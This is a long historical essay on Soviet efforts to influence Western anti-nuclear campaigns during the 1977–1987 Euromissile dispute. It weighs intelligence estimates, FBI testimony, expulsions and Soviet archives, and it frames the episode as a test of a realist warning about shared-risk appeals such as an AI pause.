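# Soviet influence on Western peace movements and the case for an AI pause

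## The missile dispute, the peace campaigns and the realist warning

In the late 1970s and the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to steer Western campaigns against nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about how far it succeeded. The campaigns grew largely out of a dispute over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet missiles were SS-20s, and the American ones were the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile.

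During the missile dispute of 1977 to 1987, peace campaigners made a shared-risk appeal, a public argument that rivals should restrain themselves together because the same danger threatens them all. Realists hold that states compete for power and security and will use any opening a rival gives them. They draw from the dispute the warning that a state can use such an appeal to restrain its opponent without restraining itself. The warning could apply to any shared danger, including the one behind current proposals to slow AI development, but the missile dispute is its main historical test.

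### From the SS-20 to the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union began replacing its SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20 in 1976 or early 1977. The old missiles ran on liquid fuel, and an enemy could hope to destroy them early in a war. The SS-20 used solid fuel, travelled by road and carried three accurate warheads. According to the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?*, many in NATO saw it as a possible first-strike weapon. *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (Cary, 2019) reports that the Soviets deployed nearly four hundred before the West installed any comparable weapon in Western Europe. In October 1983, a press report counted roughly 250 aimed at Western Europe and 175 at Asia.

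The alarm came partly from West German officials' doubt that an American president would retaliate for an attack on a German city. By the mid-1970s the superpowers had roughly equal intercontinental arsenals, so retaliating would invite an attack on an American city. The officials called this danger "decoupling", and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised it publicly in a London speech on 28 October 1977.

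Why Moscow built the SS-20 force remains unsettled. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues set out several readings in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*. One is that the missile was routine modernisation, partly in anticipation of the Pershing II and cruise missiles that American engineers had been working on since about 1970. Another is that political leaders had lost control of the Soviet military and its suppliers in Leonid Brezhnev's last years. The older reading, that the motive was plain aggression, has some support from the Soviet side. Cary quotes General Andrian Danilevich, a leading strategist, boasting afterwards that the missile let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage".

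The crowds first protested against a different weapon, the neutron bomb. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States was about to produce this warhead, which killed mainly by releasing neutrons. NATO planners wanted it for use against Soviet tanks. Critics said it killed people and spared property, and Egon Bahr, a senior figure in Schmidt's Social Democratic Party, called it a symbol of perverted thinking. Organisations under Soviet direction began protesting in July, according to *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute. The Dutch Communist Party started a campaign that drew in church groups, collected more than a million signatures and brought over 40,000 people to a demonstration in Amsterdam in March 1978.

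President Jimmy Carter had moral doubts about the weapon and wanted the Europeans to commit to it first. Schmidt also had doubts, but worked out a compromise with Carter's cabinet. In April 1978, when agreement was close, Carter declined to go ahead with production. Cary thinks this decision, however much the protests influenced it, encouraged Moscow to expect more such victories and to pay for them.

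NATO responded to the SS-20 on 12 December 1979 with what became known as the dual-track decision. Its ministers offered talks to limit the missiles and said the alliance would deploy 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles from 1983 if the talks failed. Schmidt had insisted that West Germany should not be the only continental host. Italy took 112 of the cruise missiles and Britain 160, according to Time's *Nuclear foes would change the course of Europe*, while Belgium and the Netherlands agreed only tentatively to 48 each. All the Pershings were to go to West Germany.

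Within two weeks Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew SALT II, a signed treaty limiting long-range weapons, from the Senate. His successor, Ronald Reagan, took office in January 1981 with aides who talked openly about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused. Many critics thought the offer was propaganda. They had some grounds, because Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, had argued the month before that a Soviet refusal would leave the Europeans "no alternative to modernization". Both governments therefore saw disarmament proposals partly as a way to win over West European opinion.

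The protests were the largest in the host countries since the war. In October 1981 about 250,000 people marched in Bonn, a similar number in London, and 200,000 each in Brussels and Rome. Perhaps 400,000 marched in Amsterdam in November. Two years later, as deployment approached, more than a million people protested across West Germany, and 200,000 of them formed a human chain 108 kilometres long. Opinion polls found stable majorities against the missiles in all five host countries, although at least two thirds of respondents in each still considered NATO membership essential.

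On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved deployment, and the first missiles arrived the next day. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks, which did not resume until March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which was close to the zero option that Moscow had rejected six years earlier. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

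### What the campaigners asked for

The realist warning applies very differently to the American and European peace campaigns of these years because their demands differed. The American campaign asked both superpowers to halt their nuclear buildup, while much of the European protest asked NATO to cancel its missiles even though the Soviet SS-20s were already in place.

The American campaign deliberately called for a nuclear freeze by both sides. In 1979 several American peace groups were already promoting a halt by the United States alone. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, urged them to make it bilateral and predicted that most Americans would then agree with them, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" followed in 1980. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate.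 It left the two governments to decide when and how to achieve "a mutual and verifiable freeze on the testing ..." of nuclear warheads, missiles and other delivery systems. Reductions would follow the freeze.

Forsberg's prediction about opinion was right. A poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favour of a bilateral, verifiable freeze, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, and freeze measures won that November in 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. The freeze did less well in Congress. The House rejected it by two votes in August 1982, then passed a heavily amended version in May 1983. The Senate in effect voted it down that October. Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, and said in late 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign.

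Reagan also had a strategic objection, unrelated to agents. He held that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would lock in its lead. Kennedy and Hatfield thought the two long-range arsenals were roughly equal. In Europe the objection was clearly strong, because a freeze on deployment in 1982 would have kept out every Pershing II and left the existing SS-20s in place. A demand that applies to both sides can still favour whichever is ahead when it takes effect. Moscow had rejected Washington's proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 because it would have locked the Soviet Union into inferiority. By 1982 the positions had reversed. Brezhnev called for a freeze that May, and the Soviet press praised the American campaigners. In 1983 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, took a freeze resolution to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted it over American opposition.

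The best-known West German appeal was one-sided. It came from a November 1980 meeting in Krefeld, and German History in Documents and Images provides an English version as *The Krefeld Appeal* (1980). The signatories asked the government in Bonn to "withdraw its consent to the stationing of Pershing II and cruise missiles". They made no request of the Soviet Union and did not mention the SS-20. Under NATO's decision, successful negotiations could have kept the missiles out, but the signatories asked Bonn to refuse them whatever the outcome. Some Social Democrats who wanted to keep their distance from communists signed a separate Bielefeld Appeal with the same goals.

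Other Europeans addressed both blocs. The appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END), launched in London in April 1980, called for a continent without nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal". It asked Moscow to halt production of the SS-20 and Washington not to deploy its new missiles. The text, in the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation's *European Nuclear Disarmament*, states that "guilt lies squarely upon both parties" and promises to resist manipulation by the statesmen of either side.

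Even so, END's method was less symmetrical than its aims. The historian E. P. Thompson, its most prominent British voice, explained the plan in a 1980 pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, which the Cold War International History Project's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009) reprints. Each national movement would confront its own government with "unilateral" demands. Thompson did not expect the other side to reciprocate at once. He predicted that strategists in both blocs "will seek to turn the movement to their own advantage" and that Soviet ideologues might at first look on benignly while NATO's preparations weakened. He had therefore seen the realist's point before the large marches began, but he thought the risk was worth taking and wanted campaigners to press on.

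### How Moscow organised its campaign

Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for operations to influence foreign opinion and policy. The category was broader than the American idea of covert action. Herbert Romerstein, who was on the staff of the US House intelligence committee, stresses in *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"* that it included open work, such as radio broadcasts and foreign-language magazines, as well as forgeries and secret agents.

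The Soviet Union did much of its work in the peace field through front organisations, which present themselves as independent but take direction from a state or party. The largest was the World Peace Council, which dated from 1949 and had affiliates in many countries. France expelled it in 1951 for "fifth column activities", according to the US State Department's *World Peace Council* (1982). Austria banned it in 1957, but it carried on in Vienna under cover of an International Institute for Peace until it moved to Helsinki in 1968.

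The Council's first big campaign shows why realists distrusted it. In the Stockholm Appeal of March 1950, it demanded an absolute ban on atomic weapons, and it later claimed 500 million signatures. The ban would have applied to all countries, under strict international control. But the United States then had a large lead in atomic weapons, so it would have had to give up far more than the Soviet Union.

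*Moscow and the Peace Offensive* gives the fullest account of the chain of command as American analysts understood it:

- The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's highest committee, approved the main propaganda themes and methods and ruled on any major supporting action by the KGB, the state security service.
- The International Department of the party's Central Committee, under Boris Ponomarev, managed relations with communist parties that were not in power. One of its sections dealt with the international fronts. A sister department ran the open propaganda.
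- The KGB handled covert work through a unit called Service A, which forged documents and spread false stories. The KGB also passed money secretly to cooperating groups, particularly for mass demonstrations.
- The fronts and the local communist parties carried the campaign into each country. The parties usually supplied the core staff of the fronts' national sections, Romerstein adds.

These descriptions call for some caution because they come from opponents of the Western campaigns who were writing during the dispute. Soviet documents do, however, support the upper part of the chain. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, a catalogue of party documents, includes a September 1978 decision by the Central Committee's Secretariat on financial aid to the World Peace Council, and another from April 1980 on further activities against the new American missiles. Control was looser lower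 down, and even the Heritage paper says that a communist party's part in a campaign depended on how closely it sided with Moscow, or on whether it happened to share the concern. Church groups and pacifists who marched beside communists were not part of the chain, and the paper says that many of those in the Dutch neutron bomb campaign did not know who had started it.

### The realist warning in steps

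Realists worry about this apparatus because of its place in a longer argument, which is reconstructed as a whole below. Steps 2 and 3 draw on claims that participants and historians have made about the missile dispute. Steps 1 and 4, and the general wording about "a rival", are additions that turn those claims into a warning about any appeal to shared risk.

1. The danger is real to the public. Many people fear it, with good reason or not, and will listen to a call for restraint. *(Reconstruction.)*
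2. Citizens can press the government of an open society. They cannot press the government of a closed one, or not nearly as hard.
3. The rival, if it is the closed society, therefore amplifies the appeal abroad and suppresses it at home.
4. Restraint falls on one side. The open society holds back and the rival does not. *(Reconstruction.)*

The second step comes mainly from Jeffrey Herf, an American historian whose *War by Other Means* (1991) is a history of the missile dispute in West Germany. Peters (1991), in *The Euromissile debate in retrospect*, summarizes the book's central thesis as the claim that the German Left blurred the distinction between dictatorship and democracy during the 1960s and 1970s. Herf (1983) had made a related complaint during the dispute, that the protesters were attacking the premises of the Western alliance, including that the American presence in Western Europe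 differed fundamentally from Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

Getting from there to step 2 requires a short inference. Anyone who sees the two military blocs as similar will expect similar pressure to work on both. Herf's distinction is a reason to doubt this, because a million marchers in West Germany faced a government that had to win elections, and the Politburo did not have to win any.

Schmidt is the best-placed witness for the third step. Cary writes that during the neutron bomb dispute, the chancellor wanted to stop the Soviets from showing that they could manipulate Western opinion and so paralyse NATO's decision-making. Events in Moscow in 1982 clearly illustrate the domestic half of the step. On 4 June, eleven people there, led by the 26-year-old artist Sergei Batovrin, founded an independent peace group. They called for trust between the Soviet and American peoples and an end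 to nuclear testing, and they denounced the official Soviet peace committee as an instrument of foreign policy. The Soviet state harassed and imprisoned activists while encouraging people in Bonn and Amsterdam to march against NATO's missiles.

Thompson's pamphlet contains a reply to step 2. He granted that repression would continue for a time in the East, where only a few dissidents could take part openly. But he argued that an effective Western movement would reduce tension and so remove the Eastern governments' excuse for repression. The closed societies were in fact a little less closed than the argument assumes. The East German and Czechoslovak governments faced petition drives when they accepted new Soviet missiles under pressure from Moscow, and the other Warsaw Pact allies refused to take any. This pressure was far weaker than what Schmidt faced, and most of it fell on Moscow's allies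 rather than on Moscow.

Whether step 4 holds depends heavily on what the campaigners want. It fits the Krefeld demand, since if Bonn had agreed, NATO would have lost its missiles and the Soviet Union would not have had to give up anything in return. A verified mutual freeze would have bound both sides, so the step describes it badly. Against the freeze, the realist has to rely on Reagan's argument about who is ahead or on doubts about verification. Those may be good objections, but they have little to do with foreign manipulation.

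The Soviet role may matter less to the argument than people on either side supposed. Even if Moscow had spent nothing and forged nothing, West Germans could have pressed their government while Russians could not have pressed the Politburo, so the difference between the two political systems alone could have led to one-sided restraint. Proving that the Soviet contribution was trivial therefore does not answer the realist's worry. A large Soviet budget also does not prove that the money had any effect.

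### Four questions about influence

Disputes about the Soviet role tend to shift between four questions: whether the Soviet Union intended to exploit the peace movement, what it did, whether its actions changed the movement, and whether they changed policy. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Soviet intentions are the easiest to document, because officials wrote them down. Romerstein quotes Mikhail Suslov, later the party's chief ideologist, telling foreign communists in 1949 to bring trade unions, women's groups and religious bodies into the peace movement. The aim is clear, but the speech doesn't show whether a given church group in the Netherlands heard from a communist organiser thirty years later. Plans fail, and officials sometimes exaggerate them to please their superiors. Establishing what the Soviet Union did requires records of payments, instructions and meetings,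 or testimony from people who took part.

Proof that the Soviet Union tried to influence the peace movement does not show that it changed what the movement did. Money for the World Peace Council might have paid for conferences that made no difference to anyone outside them. To show that the money changed the movement, we would need to know roughly what the protesters would have done without it, and they had plenty of their own reasons to protest. Becker-Schaum and colleagues describe a coalition that ranged from communist groups to conservative Catholics and drew many of its people from earlier campaigns against nuclear power stations. Its members argued about whether working with communists would make them dependent. Nehring and Ziemann (2012), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, go further and reject the picture of activists as mere representatives of communist interests.

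Influence on policy is a separate question. A government can ignore a very large movement, as Bonn did in November 1983. It can also do what a rival wants for its own reasons, and Carter's unease about the neutron bomb was plausibly one such reason. A result that pleased Moscow is therefore weak evidence that Moscow caused it. Cary reports that Soviet calculations gradually came to include the belief that Western protesters would prevent NATO's deployment. This is good evidence of what Soviet leaders hoped for, but it does not show that the protests changed policy, and the missiles arrived anyway.

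## What Western intelligence agencies reported at the time

Western intelligence agencies were well placed to learn what Soviet officials did, because they watched embassies, ran informers and questioned defectors. The most important American reports on the peace movements were a classified estimate on Western Europe in May 1982 and the FBI's testimony to a closed session of a House committee that July. Both were more cautious than President Reagan's public statements that autumn, but three intelligence chiefs dissented from the estimate because they thought it understated Moscow's role.

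### The estimate of May 1982

On 25 May 1982 the director of central intelligence issued *The Peace Movement in Western Europe*, a Special National Intelligence Estimate. It was a joint paper by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence chiefs of the four armed services. Footnotes recorded where any of them disagreed.

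The analysts judged that the movement's roots were "indigenous". They traced its growth to fear of nuclear war, the failure of SALT II, NATO's missile decision and American statements that many Europeans found bellicose. But they called Moscow's efforts "an important factor" in how quickly and effectively opposition had formed after December 1979. They therefore credited the Soviet Union mainly with speeding up the mobilisation, and much less with creating the feelings behind it.

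The analysts thought Moscow wanted to divide NATO and stop the missiles "without any need for Soviet concessions at Geneva". Realists warn about this kind of one-sided restraint. The analysts also noted that many protesters focused on Western weapons because they believed they could not affect Soviet decisions.

The methods came largely from the neutron bomb campaign of 1977–78. Soviet officials gave the leaders of the Dutch Communist Party guidance, sometimes without other members' knowledge. In early 1982 two officials from Moscow told senior figures in another West European communist party, unnamed in the estimate, that this was the critical year for mobilising against the missiles. They offered extra support for propaganda that would play down the crisis in Poland. West Berlin's communists responded to Soviet pressure to keep demonstrators from criticising the SS-20. In West Germany the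 Communist Party worked through a front group, the German Peace Union, and joined the Greens and others in organising the Krefeld Appeal. Communist involvement may help explain why the appeal left out the SS-20, though the analysts did not make that connection. The analysts gave few sources, so outsiders cannot check most of these claims.

The table shows what the CIA and its partners thought the campaign had achieved in each country and what they expected to happen to the missiles.

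| Country | Soviet or communist effect | Outlook for the missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Probably the greatest, on a public that was already receptive | Odds heavily against deployment |
| West Germany | Strong; Moscow was quick to exploit momentum from the Dutch movement | Movement too weak and divided to force a rejection, but indefinite delay possible |
| Belgium | Small Communist Party, split over Afghanistan and Poland | Rejection likely if West Germany rejected the missiles first |
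| Britain | Smaller | In doubt only after a major change, such as a Labour government |
| Italy | Smaller; the Communist Party was quarrelling with Moscow over Poland | In doubt only after major political change |
| France | Smaller; few people came to communist rallies | No missiles planned |

The Soviet campaign achieved less in Italy and France, the only countries where the communist party had much popular support, than in the Netherlands, where the party was tiny. Moscow may have done best where the public already agreed with it, or small parties may have been more obedient. Italy fits the second explanation fairly well, because a party that could win millions of votes needed Soviet approval less.

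The campaign also had results Moscow did not want. Revelations about KGB contacts with Danish peace groups damaged such groups across Scandinavia. Western campaigners were increasingly raising the issue of the SS-20, and the analysts wrote that the Soviets "seem unable to put a stop to this development". In East Germany, the official peace campaign encouraged young people and Lutherans to start their own. The authorities tolerated their demonstration in Dresden on 13 February 1982 but then tried to contain the movement.

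The best-known finding is that the West European movement had enough momentum to remain a political force without Soviet help. This judgment was about 1982 and afterwards, and leaves open whether the movement would have grown so large if Moscow had stayed out. The CIA addressed that question in a separate paper, *Soviet Involvement in the West European Peace Movement*, which is undated but seems to come from the winter of 1981–82. It wrote that strong antinuclear movements "probably would have developed" in all the host countries without Soviet or communist involvement, with Italy as a possible exception. It called communist infiltration, funding and influence "secondary factors".

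In the same paper, the CIA estimated that the United States would have had to spend more than $100 million to duplicate the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb. The figure does not measure what Moscow spent or how much money reached any peace group.

### The three dissenting chiefs

The director of the DIA and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Marine Corps disagreed in a long footnote to the estimate's key judgments. They accepted that the peace movement had significant support but thought the main text exaggerated how widespread it was. They believed the support came mainly from small but active and well-placed left-wing groups. Several West European governments were fragile coalitions, so a determined minority could have a large effect on them.

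They also attributed a much bigger role to Moscow, writing that "Soviet coordination and direction" had given the movement "much of its impetus and anti-US coloration". They wrote that local communist parties and front groups brought separate non-communist groups into a united effort, held together by overlapping memberships and boards. According to a second footnote, communist parties initiated and guided the movement's activities, and the West German and Dutch parties in particular served Soviet policy more than the main text implied.

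The two views conflict less than they first appear to, because the majority mainly explained why so many people were afraid, while the dissenters mainly explained why scattered groups acted together. Fear does not automatically lead people to organise, and the majority agreed that communists mattered far more in the movement than their numbers would suggest. Anyone with membership lists could check the dissenters' claim about overlapping boards.

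The estimate also contained evidence against the view that Moscow directed the movement. Its opinion polls showed opposition to the missiles well beyond the organised left. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, which led the opposition in the Netherlands, had more than 400 local chapters and did not need communists to build its network. The analysts listed the council among the groups that the Soviets had penetrated, but this could mean anything from having an informer at meetings to influencing decisions. According to the CIA's separate paper, the council was a stronger force in the Dutch movement than the Communist Party, and the largest demonstrations owed more to non-communist organisers than to Soviet ones. Leaders of the West German Greens publicly denounced communist attempts to stage-manage the protests planned for Reagan's visit in June 1982. If Moscow had been directing the movement,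 it should have been able to prevent that quarrel and keep the SS-20 out of the discussion.

On the printed evidence, the majority has the better case on direction, but the dissenters may have been right about coordination in some places, especially West Germany. They referred to "considerable evidence" about the communist parties but did not present it.

The interests of the armed services may have played some part in the dissent, but they don't predict who dissented. The Army's intelligence chief signed the footnotes on Moscow's role, and the Army was going to operate the Pershing II. But the Marine Corps intelligence chief also signed, although his service had no missile in the dispute. The Air Force was going to operate the cruise missiles, yet its intelligence chief did not sign. Neither did the Navy's, although both men joined a smaller dissent about the views of West German youth.

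### Expulsions in Denmark and Switzerland

Governments gave more detail when they expelled someone. In October 1981 Denmark declared Vladimir Merkulov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen, persona non grata. According to the CIA, he was expelled for infiltrating local peace and anti-NATO groups and for other subversive activities. Time's *The KGB* reports that Danish intelligence had also monitored secret meetings over several years between Arne Petersen, a Danish writer and peace activist, and three KGB agents. The Danish Ministry of Justice said the KGB had promised to help pay for advertisements, sponsored by Petersen, in which prominent Danish artists called for Scandinavia to become a nuclear-free zone.

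If the ministry was right, the KGB had a long secret relationship with a campaigner and offered money for a particular project. That would not show that the artists knew about the offer or would have kept quiet without it. The account was a ministry's allegation, not a court's verdict on Petersen, and it became less precise as others repeated it. In November 1982 the *Washington Post* summarised an American report on the case as saying that a KGB officer had been expelled for funding "pro-freeze work", although a Nordic nuclear-free zone and the American freeze were different proposals.

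The Swiss case came later. On 29 April 1983 Switzerland announced that it was expelling Alexei Dumov, the correspondent of the Soviet news agency Novosti, and closing the agency's office in Bern. A few days later it expelled Leonid Ovchinnikov, a Soviet diplomat in Geneva and reportedly the KGB officer who supervised Dumov. A State Department report of September 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Active Measures*, lists what the Swiss authorities said Dumov had done:

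- took part in some way in a peace demonstration in Bern on 5 December 1981 and in the Swiss Appeal for Peace and Against Nuclear War;
- helped to organise a demonstration in the Swiss parliament in 1982;
- encouraged Swiss citizens to refuse compulsory military service;
- cooperated closely with a youth group that took up paramilitary training and joined a violent demonstration;
- circulated reports that falsely linked Swiss intelligence to the death of a Soviet delegate, who had died of natural causes.

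In a summary box, the State Department added that Dumov had passed money and guidance to parts of the Swiss peace movement, but its list of the Swiss findings does not include money. The list also uses the word "involvement" for both the Bern demonstration and the appeal, which could mean planning them or only advising the planners.

Norway had similar cases. In November 1981 the government expelled a suspected KGB agent who, according to Time, had offered Norwegians bribes to write to newspapers against NATO's missiles. In June 1983 it expelled a Soviet assistant military attaché for espionage, and the Oslo press reported attempts to gain influence in the peace movement as well.

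None of these three countries was due to receive the missiles. West Germany was, but an official investigation there after the mass demonstrations of 1981 found only circumstantial evidence of KGB involvement and no absolute proof. The public evidence for the Netherlands came largely from newspaper reports. In November 1982 *De Telegraaf* described Dutch intelligence analyses that referred to clear proof of Soviet involvement and to close cooperation between the Dutch Communist Party and Moscow. The best public evidence of Soviet activity therefore comes from countries where that activity could do little to stop deployment. The lack of expulsions from West Germany does not show that the KGB was idle there, since Bonn may have had diplomatic reasons to avoid them.

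Exposing Soviet influence operations was useful to American officials because, as the CIA noted, it had discredited Soviet diplomacy and made some of the larger peace groups more alert to communist attempts to influence them. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) explains that the department chaired an interagency working group responsible for both analysing Soviet active measures and responding to them. This gave the group good reason to publicise the cases it found. Yet the department conceded in its 1983 report that the impact of active measures was hard to assess and that their record in Europe was "uneven".

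### Reagan's accusation

President Reagan publicly alleged foreign involvement in the American peace movement before the public had seen the main evidence for it. At a press conference on 11 November 1982, a reporter asked him whether there was any evidence of such involvement. According to White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), Reagan replied that there was "plenty of evidence" and that journalists had published some of it. He said that the overwhelming majority of freeze supporters were sincere, but that "foreign agents" had been involved in organising some big demonstrations, including the one in New York, to "help create and keep such a movement going".

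The claim that Soviet agents took part in planning a rally is separate from the claim that they helped to create the movement behind it.

The next day the White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, read reporters a list of sources that included State Department reports, a February 1980 House committee report, several magazine articles and studies by conservative organisations. A television report that day pointed out that neither the State Department's KGB report nor the House report mentioned the American freeze movement. The CIA and the FBI declined to comment. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, said that no intelligence agency had ever made "the least suggestion" that Soviet influence was behind the freeze.

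In *The KGB's Magical War for "Peace"*, published by *Reader's Digest*, John Barron described a movement of mostly patriotic, sensible people that agents of communism had penetrated and manipulated. He wrote that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the freeze campaign. He based this partly on the participation of Yuri Kapralov, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy, in a March meeting in Washington where about 300 activists planned their campaign. Barron identified Kapralov as a KGB officer, citing unnamed intelligence services.

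The organisers replied that they had invited Soviet speakers for information and that everyone knew who they were. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, the Soviet guests were not enthusiastic about a freeze and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead. If so, it is less likely that they were there to launch a freeze campaign.

When the *Washington Post* asked about the sources, Barron declined to name the services and said the president had confirmed the data. Meanwhile, the White House was citing Barron's article as evidence for what the president had said. Each relied on the other, and readers had no independent way to check either. A copy of the article in the Reagan Library shows that a senator who attacked the group Peace Links in a floor statement then asked to put the article in the congressional record, which gave the claims a more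 official setting but added no evidence.

The article also cast suspicion on Terry Provance, who promoted the freeze and directed disarmament work at the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. It reported that he had attended the first meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group. The rebuttal in The Christian Science Monitor said that Provance stayed for two hours, to make sure the Quaker committee was not involved, and that nobody had shown that any freeze leader was connected to the Soviet Union. Senator Hatfield, a sponsor of the freeze resolution, said he would demand the names of the agents. The White House's list of reports and articles was no substitute for those names, and the January memorandum to Reagan named no agents or American accomplices.

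### What the FBI told Congress

Better evidence already existed in closed testimony to the House intelligence committee, which held hearings on Soviet active measures on 13 and 14 July 1982. The witnesses included Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence, and Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB defector. White House staff later copied out the passages from O'Malley's testimony they thought most useful, and the Reagan Library has the extracts.

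O'Malley described Soviet influence as reaching American organisations through the Communist Party USA. The KGB had secretly passed money to the party on behalf of the Soviet party. Soviet officials in Washington and at the United Nations in New York regularly met members of the American party and gave them guidance. In 1979 the American party assigned two longtime members to set up the US Peace Council, an American chapter of the World Peace Council, and party members received its key posts.

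KGB officers had also recently told their own contacts to pay serious attention to the antiwar movement, especially to coalitions among its factions. They asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. They particularly wanted to know about the movement's slogans, political platforms and plans, and its relations with European groups. These requests show that the KGB intended to exploit the movement, but they also suggest that it did not run the movement, since it had to ask about the movement's plans.

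O'Malley's evidence partly supported Reagan, who had mentioned New York. On 12 June 1982 about 500,000 people had marched there during a United Nations session on disarmament. O'Malley testified that the US Peace Council, the World Peace Council and American communists were "actively involved in the planning and implementation" of the demonstration, but said he would not attribute the large turnout to any of them. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 20 December, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), gave more of the FBI's account. The Communist Party belonged to the coalition that coordinated the rally, and the US Peace Council had reportedly tried to turn the protest's theme away from the Soviet Union and against the United States.

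O'Malley's strongest statement in support of Reagan's side was that the World Peace Council had "taken a direct hand in organizing and mobilizing the American peace movement". According to Time, he also judged that the KGB had so far not manipulated the movement "significantly". Both statements can be true, since an organisation can work hard inside a coalition and have little effect on it.

The FBI could discover whom a Soviet officer met, what the officer asked for and sometimes where money went. In the extracts from the testimony, O'Malley traced the money to the Communist Party but not to the freeze campaign or the rally. The extracts also do not show how many contacts did what the KGB asked. Surveillance of Soviet officers could not reveal what the June rally would have been like without communist help.

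Another American document counts against the idea that Moscow helped to create the freeze movement. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the government, completed a memorandum on the Soviet position twelve days after Reagan's press conference. It concluded that Soviet leaders had praised the movement in general terms but had carefully avoided endorsing any specific American proposal. The movement's strength in the United States had seemed to surprise Soviet commentators in the spring of 1982. Their surprise would be unexpected if the Soviets had planned the movement, but it is not decisive evidence, because the commentators may not have known what the KGB was doing.

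### What the House committee concluded

The committee released an edited record of the hearings on 10 December 1982. Its chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the press that the hearings "provide no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate" the freeze movement. He also said that Soviet agents had no significant influence on it. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page, under a headline stating that the Soviets had affected the protests very little.

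This was Boland's own opinion and not a finding of the committee, as an American Bar Association newsletter in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures"* (1983) pointed out. The newsletter was unsympathetic to Boland's view and complained that the press had ignored most of the testimony, but it seems to have been right on this point. The committee published the witnesses' testimony, and there is no sign that it voted on a conclusion about the freeze.

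According to the transcript of the second day, also in the Reagan Library, Boland said the committee wanted to know how extensive and effective Soviet propaganda was around the world and how to counteract it. The hearings were not an investigation of the freeze movement either. Boland's statement therefore means only that two days of general hearings produced no evidence of Soviet control. A long inquiry into the movement itself would have been a stronger test, but nobody had carried one out.

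The *Wall Street Journal* thought Boland was refuting a claim that even severe critics had not made. Its editors accepted that most freeze supporters were sincere and that the movement would have existed without communist initiative. But they argued that communists had shifted attention from the Soviet military buildup to Reagan's defence programmes, and pointed out that few if any signs in the New York march opposed the occupation of Afghanistan. This argument is more reasonable than the claim that communists created the movement. The missing signs are weak evidence for it, though, because people who protest in New York usually want to change their own government's policy.

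### How the White House used the testimony

White House staff saw the record of the hearings mainly as a defence of what the president had already said. On 13 December 1982, three days after its release, Walt Raymond of the National Security Council staff sent extracts to a press officer and suggested they might make a useful press handout. On 4 January 1983 his colleague Kenneth deGraffenreid wrote to William Clark, the national security adviser, complaining that the press had claimed the committee's report did not support the president's statement, when "it does precisely that". DeGraffenreid was treating testimony by witnesses as a report by the committee.

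DeGraffenreid was more careful in a second memorandum of the same day, in the Reagan Library's 1983 folder. He advised that Reagan should say nothing further on the subject, and defended the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". O'Malley's testimony supports that statement, but it does not support Reagan's claim in November that foreign agents helped to create the movement.

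Clark sent the longer set of extracts to Reagan at Camp David on 8 January. It included the evidence of Soviet activity and the FBI's main qualification, O'Malley's sentence about the turnout in New York. DeGraffenreid had also drafted a short talking point for Reagan's next news conference. It quoted O'Malley on the KGB's instructions to its contacts but left out the sentence about the turnout.

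## What Soviet-bloc archives and defectors show

Party records that became available to historians after 1989 show that the Soviet leadership ordered a campaign against NATO's missiles, and that a West German group under East German control organised the Krefeld Appeal. The records are much weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved, because the officials who wrote them often had reasons to exaggerate and no good way to measure results.

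### From the Politburo to West German groups

Moscow tried ordinary persuasion early on. On 1 February 1980, seven weeks after NATO's decision, the Politburo approved messages to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor who chaired the Socialist International, and to Kalevi Sorsa, the leader of Finland's Social Democrats. The Bukovsky Archive's *Brandt / Sorsa* (2016) contains an extract from the minutes. Neither man was a communist, and receiving a message from Moscow did not make either an agent.

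On 15 April 1980 the Secretariat of the Central Committee issued a decree on additional measures to activate the wider public against the new American missiles. The document was four pages long, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *April to June 1980*. All the Central Committee's secretaries, including Mikhail Gorbachev, approved it that day, and the Politburo then ratified it. The Secretariat also dealt that day with a reply from Soviet doctors to American scientists who had written about the danger of nuclear war.

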